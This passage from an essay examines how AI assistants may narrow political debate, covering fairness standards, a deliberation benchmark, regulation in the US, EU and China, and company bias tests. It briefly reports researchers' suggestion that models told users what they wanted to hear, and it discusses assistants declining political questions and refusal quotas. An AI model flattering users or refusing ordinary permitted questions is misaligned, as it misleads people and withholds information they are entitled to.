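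Between late 2022 and 2025, most model families became more varied by this measure. Their scores should have fallen if the training loop were already causing serious losses of variety. But every model was less varied than an ordinary web search, and larger models were less varied than smaller ones. The measure counts false claims as distinct claims, so some of the smaller models' variety may be mistakes. Giving models access to search results increased variety. This can be consistent with Druck and Smith, despite the apparent conflict, because search helps while the pages it finds were written by many different people, but it could reduce variety if AI came to write most of them.

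People may also push back. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 12 of the 55 people with an assistant refused to let it write any of their text. A backlash could widen the range of views if people came to value posts because a chatbot clearly hadn't written them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn from an AI that followed the population's average belief. Access to the AI left the population no better off in the long run, unless people could reject what they had copied if it failed, and then learn for themselves.

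That remedy works best when failure is easy to see. Someone who copies a bad recipe finds out when they taste it, but adopting a common opinion about the football ground produces no such signal, so any correction depends on whether people who disagree are willing to say so.

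## Standards of fairness and rules for political answers

A government or company that wanted to stop AI assistants from narrowing public debate could set a rule for their political answers. The rule would have to define a fair answer, and there are at least five ways to do that. In the football ground dispute, these definitions give very different results when a newcomer asks an assistant whether the council should let the developer build. The town's 100 residents hold five views, from the 35 who want more homes to the 8 who want a referendum.

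| Standard | What the newcomer gets |
|---|---|
| Declining to take sides | A statement that the assistant has no opinion on the plan, perhaps with some background |
| Equal treatment of opposing requests | Whatever the newcomer asks for, as long as a letter for the flats would be as good as a letter against them |
| Proportion to the public | In a 300-word answer, about 105 words on homes, 90 on green space and 24 on a referendum |
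| Coverage of all reasonable views | All five views, however few people hold them |
| Agreement with informed deliberation | An answer that changes minds in the same direction as a well-run discussion among residents would |

### What each standard gets wrong

Declining to answer is the simplest rule to write, but an assistant can follow it and tell the newcomer nothing about the sewers. Somebody also has to list the subjects the rule covers. If the list includes the flats but not the sewers, the assistant will decline questions about the flats and answer freely about the sewers. Journalists face the same choice when they decide which disputes belong in Hallin's sphere of legitimate controversy.

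Refusals are also easy to get around. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. Most that declined at first chose an answer after one or two reminders. Only Gemini consistently refused, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it.

Equal treatment of two sides is easy to test. A researcher asks for a letter in favour of the flats and a letter against them, then checks whether one is shorter, weaker or more heavily qualified. But if people hold five different views, there are ten possible pairs, and this test covers only one. In the Swedish study, models would argue for nearly any side on request but still favoured some views when nobody named a side, so an assistant could pass this test and still give the newcomer a slanted summary. Equal treatment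 is also the wrong aim when the evidence favours one side. If repeated tests have found nothing harmful in the soil, a letter that calls it toxic needs a warning that the opposing letter doesn't.

Giving each view space in proportion to its support would help correct people's mistaken guesses about their neighbours. But it requires a recent survey, which few towns have. An assistant that estimated opinion from what people say in public would repeat the distortion of the council meeting where shopkeepers did most of the talking. It would also have to choose whose opinions to count, since the county's residents may want the flats more than the town's do. And the rule ignores evidence. If only three residents have noticed that the ground floods, a 300-word answer would give the flooding 9 words.

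Researchers already use the Overton score to measure coverage of reasonable views, but the score depends on somebody's definition of "reasonable". If a regulator required assistants to include every reasonable view, officials or judges would have to decide issue by issue which views qualify, in effect setting an official range of acceptable opinion.

### Comparing AI with informed deliberation

One way to avoid such a list is to look at how people's opinions change instead of what an answer contains. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling for a similar purpose in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers suggests how public opinion would shift if people had time to study the issue.

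*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used these changes as a yardstick for AI. Its 65 policy proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half dealt with how chatbots should behave, and the rest with taxes, benefits, voting rules and climate policy. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated some of the proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model. The others talked to it about travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of using a chatbot at all.

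The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Of the people who had one, 44% said it had changed their view of at least one proposal. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it after these conversations too. This held for the political questions and the questions about chatbots, but not among people who had talked about travel.

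The finding is mildly reassuring about slant, because the models mostly moved opinion in the same direction as informed discussion had. But this was a tendency across dozens of proposals, and a model that shares it could still push people the other way on one important issue.

The deliberative polls had brought people closer together, but the AI conversations did not. On the political questions, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear.

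Another possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll meet their opponents. A resident who spends a weekend with somebody worried about the sewers may find that person sensible, even if the argument doesn't convince her. Meeting that person could widen her range of reasonable opinions more than reading a good summary of the same argument. Neither the polls nor the AI experiment measured this effect.

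Deliberation has other weaknesses as a standard. The organisers choose the experts and write the briefing. Results go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll. An assistant might have better information than the experts, in which case disagreeing with the poll would count in its favour. The researchers don't recommend training models to match the polls, and it isn't practical for towns to hold a poll on every planning dispute.

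For a question like the newcomer's, the least harmful rule is probably to present the main views with the evidence for each, and to say how many people hold each view where a survey exists. Somebody still has to choose which views to include, but readers can see the choice and object to it.

### The United States regulates what its government buys

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not the ones the public uses. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued that December, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order's two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", meaning accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally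 build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them.

The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap in the neutrality principle. An unplanned slant that a model picked up from its training text doesn't seem to breach it, though it might breach the principle about truth. The exception for judgements that users can find out about is also generous, because a company could give its model a slanted instruction and argue that publishing it was enough.

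The memo mostly deals with paperwork. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that it reads like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts and that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. Vendors must supply their usage policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, the results of tests that pair opposing political prompts, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory policy for its own purchases. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

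The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), compares the first two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, by Will (2026), describes the final version.

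| Version | What the contractor must do | How it treats ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI follows the two principles | Names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma |
| June draft | Ensure that it follows them | Bans manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogma", with no example |
| Final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively | Drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements |

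The change followed objections to parts of the June draft from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. A formal rulemaking will follow and could change its wording, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

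The final clause requires less of contractors, but the government kept its strongest power, which is to test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and to suspend the model at any time. Under the June draft, the government didn't have to reveal its benchmarks unless it penalised a contractor for bias. A company that can't see the benchmarks has to guess which answers would pass, and the safest guess is the answers the current administration would like.

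These rules could affect the public too. A company can configure a separate version for the government, but if it retrains its main model to pass a federal test, the model's answers change for all its users.

Going further would be difficult because the First Amendment protects private speech from government control. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 2024, in a case about social media, the Court said a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. It is less clear whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does.

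Broadcasting was an exception from 1949 to 1987, when the fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial public issues and include contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, an argument that would be hard to make about chatbots. The regulator dropped the doctrine after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. A coverage rule for AI could have the same result if companies found it easier to have their assistants decline to discuss those subjects.

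Officials can also apply pressure without making a new rule. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

### The European Union regulates risk

European rules apply to widely used AI assistants, but Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that these rules would not stop the kind of bias they found in edited posts, so an AI tool could legally shift what a user's post says about gun control. Much of the AI Act, the main European law on AI, already applies, though they describe it as not yet in force. It will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Legislators also postponed most duties for high-risk systems that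 year, to December 2027, Mills reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

| What the AI Act requires | Applies from | Does it cover an unintended slant? |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | February 2025 | Very unlikely |
| Makers of general-purpose models document how they trained and tested them | August 2025 | Unclear, because the law doesn't say whether they must test for opinion bias |
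| Makers of the most powerful models assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025 | Probably not, according to Tsirtsis and colleagues |
| Publishers label AI-written text on matters of public interest | August 2026 | Only as a label, and not if a human editor takes responsibility |
| Strict duties for systems intended to influence votes | December 2027 | No, because nobody intends the slant |

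Most of these provisions apply only where there is intention, deception or serious harm. An edit that makes a post slightly more favourable to feminism involves none of these, even if a million people accept similar edits.

A code of practice partly fills this gap. Companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties for the most powerful models, according to the independent site artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must then always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The wider list of risks includes harm to democratic processes, according to an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), and a company could examine its model's slant under that heading. But companies don't have to sign the code, and a slant that comes from a model's training text isn't manipulation in the usual sense.

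The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, is more promising. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). ChatGPT must meet the extra duties from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

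The designation may leave out much of what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI reported 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function might still fall under the law as a system related to the search engine. They also point out that the risk assessment must cover media pluralism, which should include ChatGPT's choice of publishers to cite. If the Commission accepts a narrow reading, the designation would cover an answer about the football ground if ChatGPT searched the web for it, but not if it answered from its training.

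Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased edits as a systemic risk under the EU's Digital Services Act, because biased text needn't be false and nobody has shown that it harms public debate. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the law against companies that openly oppose it. Their doubt about enforcement is reasonable, but they may be too pessimistic about the law itself, which covers negative effects on civic discourse even if nobody intended them and the text is true. Evidence of those effects is missing. The law gives vetted researchers access to companies' data to look for it, and the German organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

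### China regulates the answers themselves

China requires the content that generative AI produces to uphold "core socialist values", whatever the company intended. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set test scores for meeting such requirements. A company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

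The second set includes questions about China's political system, its history and its national heroes. To meet the standard, a company's model therefore has to answer these questions, and in a way the authorities accept. Such answers probably influence which opinions people consider reasonable more than refusals do, because users are more likely to notice a refusal.

### Tests that companies run on themselves

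OpenAI published a test for political bias in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

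Anthropic's test, published that November, measures whether a model treats opposing requests equally. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and another model judges whether the two answers in each pair are equally helpful and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The companies have released newer models since, so the method is now more useful than the ranking. However, the method leaves out requests that name no side. In the Swedish study, a later version of Grok answered such requests with one-sided text on far more issues than OpenAI's model did, even though Grok 4 had scored higher than GPT-5 on Anthropic's test.

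Brookings criticises both companies for not being open enough about how they developed their tests, whether anyone could game them and whether outsiders had audited them. This criticism is more justified for OpenAI, which did not release enough detail for others to repeat its test, than for Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading method. Brookings' call for a shared standard is more persuasive, because without one a company can publish whichever test suits it. When Brookings gave Grok two political quizzes, one showed a clear move to the right, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

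xAI also publishes the standing instructions for Grok, and Anthropic publishes those for its Claude apps. OpenAI publishes a long description of how its models should behave. Published instructions made the abortion audit of X's "Explain this post" button possible. The researchers also found that a guideline to include only context and background made Grok's claims more neutral. But instructions don't show what a model learned in training, so publishing them would not have exposed the bias in edited posts.

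### Who should define neutrality?

The main objection to rules on political content is that a government that can define neutrality can use the definition to decide which opinions are acceptable. China's test scores show how this can happen. The American order is much milder but has the same problem. Brookings notes that the order lists unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the ideas it treats as ideological. Many Americans hold these ideas and many reject them, so they are part of an ordinary political dispute. Classing them as ideology moves one side closer to the limit of what an official assistant may say, and the next president could do the same to the other side.

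Supporters of regulation can reply that owners already make these decisions, with less scrutiny. Voters had no say in the instruction for Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. The text of a law is public, and voters can reject it or courts can strike it down, whereas a company can change its model's answers overnight without telling anyone.

The reply is right about secrecy, but it understates how much more power a government has than an owner. When an owner slants one assistant, people can still compare its answers with those of other assistants and switch. A government can impose the same definition of a neutral answer on every assistant at once, leaving people without the comparison that would help them notice. This is a good reason to prefer rules that expose owners' choices over rules that define a neutral answer. For example, a law could require a company to publish its instructions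 and test results without taking any position on what an assistant should tell people about abortion.

Even rules about openness leave officials some discretion. The European Commission has to decide which effects on civic discourse count as negative, and it could be tempted to include criticism of itself. Publishing its reasons and evidence would make that harder. The GSA's right to test models would also be less worrying if the agency had to publish its benchmarks.

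### What each remedy could change

The main alternatives to a content rule are disclosure, outside audits, researcher access and a choice of several assistants. Each addresses a different part of the argument that AI could shift what the public considers reasonable.

| Remedy | The part of the argument it addresses |
|---|---|
| Telling users about a slant | Answers change people's opinions or perceived norms |
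| Outside audits | Answers present a different range of positions from the public's |
| Researcher access to usage data | Enough people meet similar answers, and the effects last or grow |
| A choice of several assistants | Enough people meet similar answers |

Telling users about a slant is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Warnings made people more resistant to a chatbot that argued with them, but had no effect when an assistant suggested text for their essays. Disclosure to users also doesn't reach the people who read what they write. Even if a resident's letter about the football ground is labelled as written with AI help, her neighbours can't tell which way the AI changed it.

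Audits are the most developed remedy, and outsiders can do many of them without a company's permission. They can show that a model favours one side or leaves out an issue such as sewers, but not whether anybody read the answer or changed their mind. Many also test the model outside the app, so they miss how the app's memory and instructions affect its answers.

With access to usage records, researchers could answer questions that audits can't. They could count how many people ask about a dispute, compare the answers different users get and check whether a new model's answers are narrower than the old one's. By combining the records with repeated surveys, they could also see whether perceived norms change afterwards. The obstacle is privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Researchers could often work with counts and anonymised answers instead of whole conversations,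 but it would then be harder to link an answer to its effect on a particular person.

A choice of assistants helps only if the assistants differ. The six models in the DeliberationBench experiment had nearly the same influence on people's opinions, although people liked some of them much more than others. Some companies deliberately offer a different product. Brookings tested Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, and found that it gave conservative answers to almost every question, though its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied between attempts. Brookings also tested Truth Search, from Trump's network Truth Social, which cited mostly conservative outlets but still came out left of centre on both quizzes, probably because it runs on another company's answer engine.

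If people chose assistants that matched their politics, fewer of them would see the same answers. But each group might then develop its own idea of what is reasonable, and someone who had only used Arya could find their neighbours' views harder to understand. Showing several models' answers side by side would avoid dividing people this way. In the coverage study, eight models together covered far more of the public's views than any single model. A search engine could offer this comparison for political questions without anyone having to define a neutral answer.
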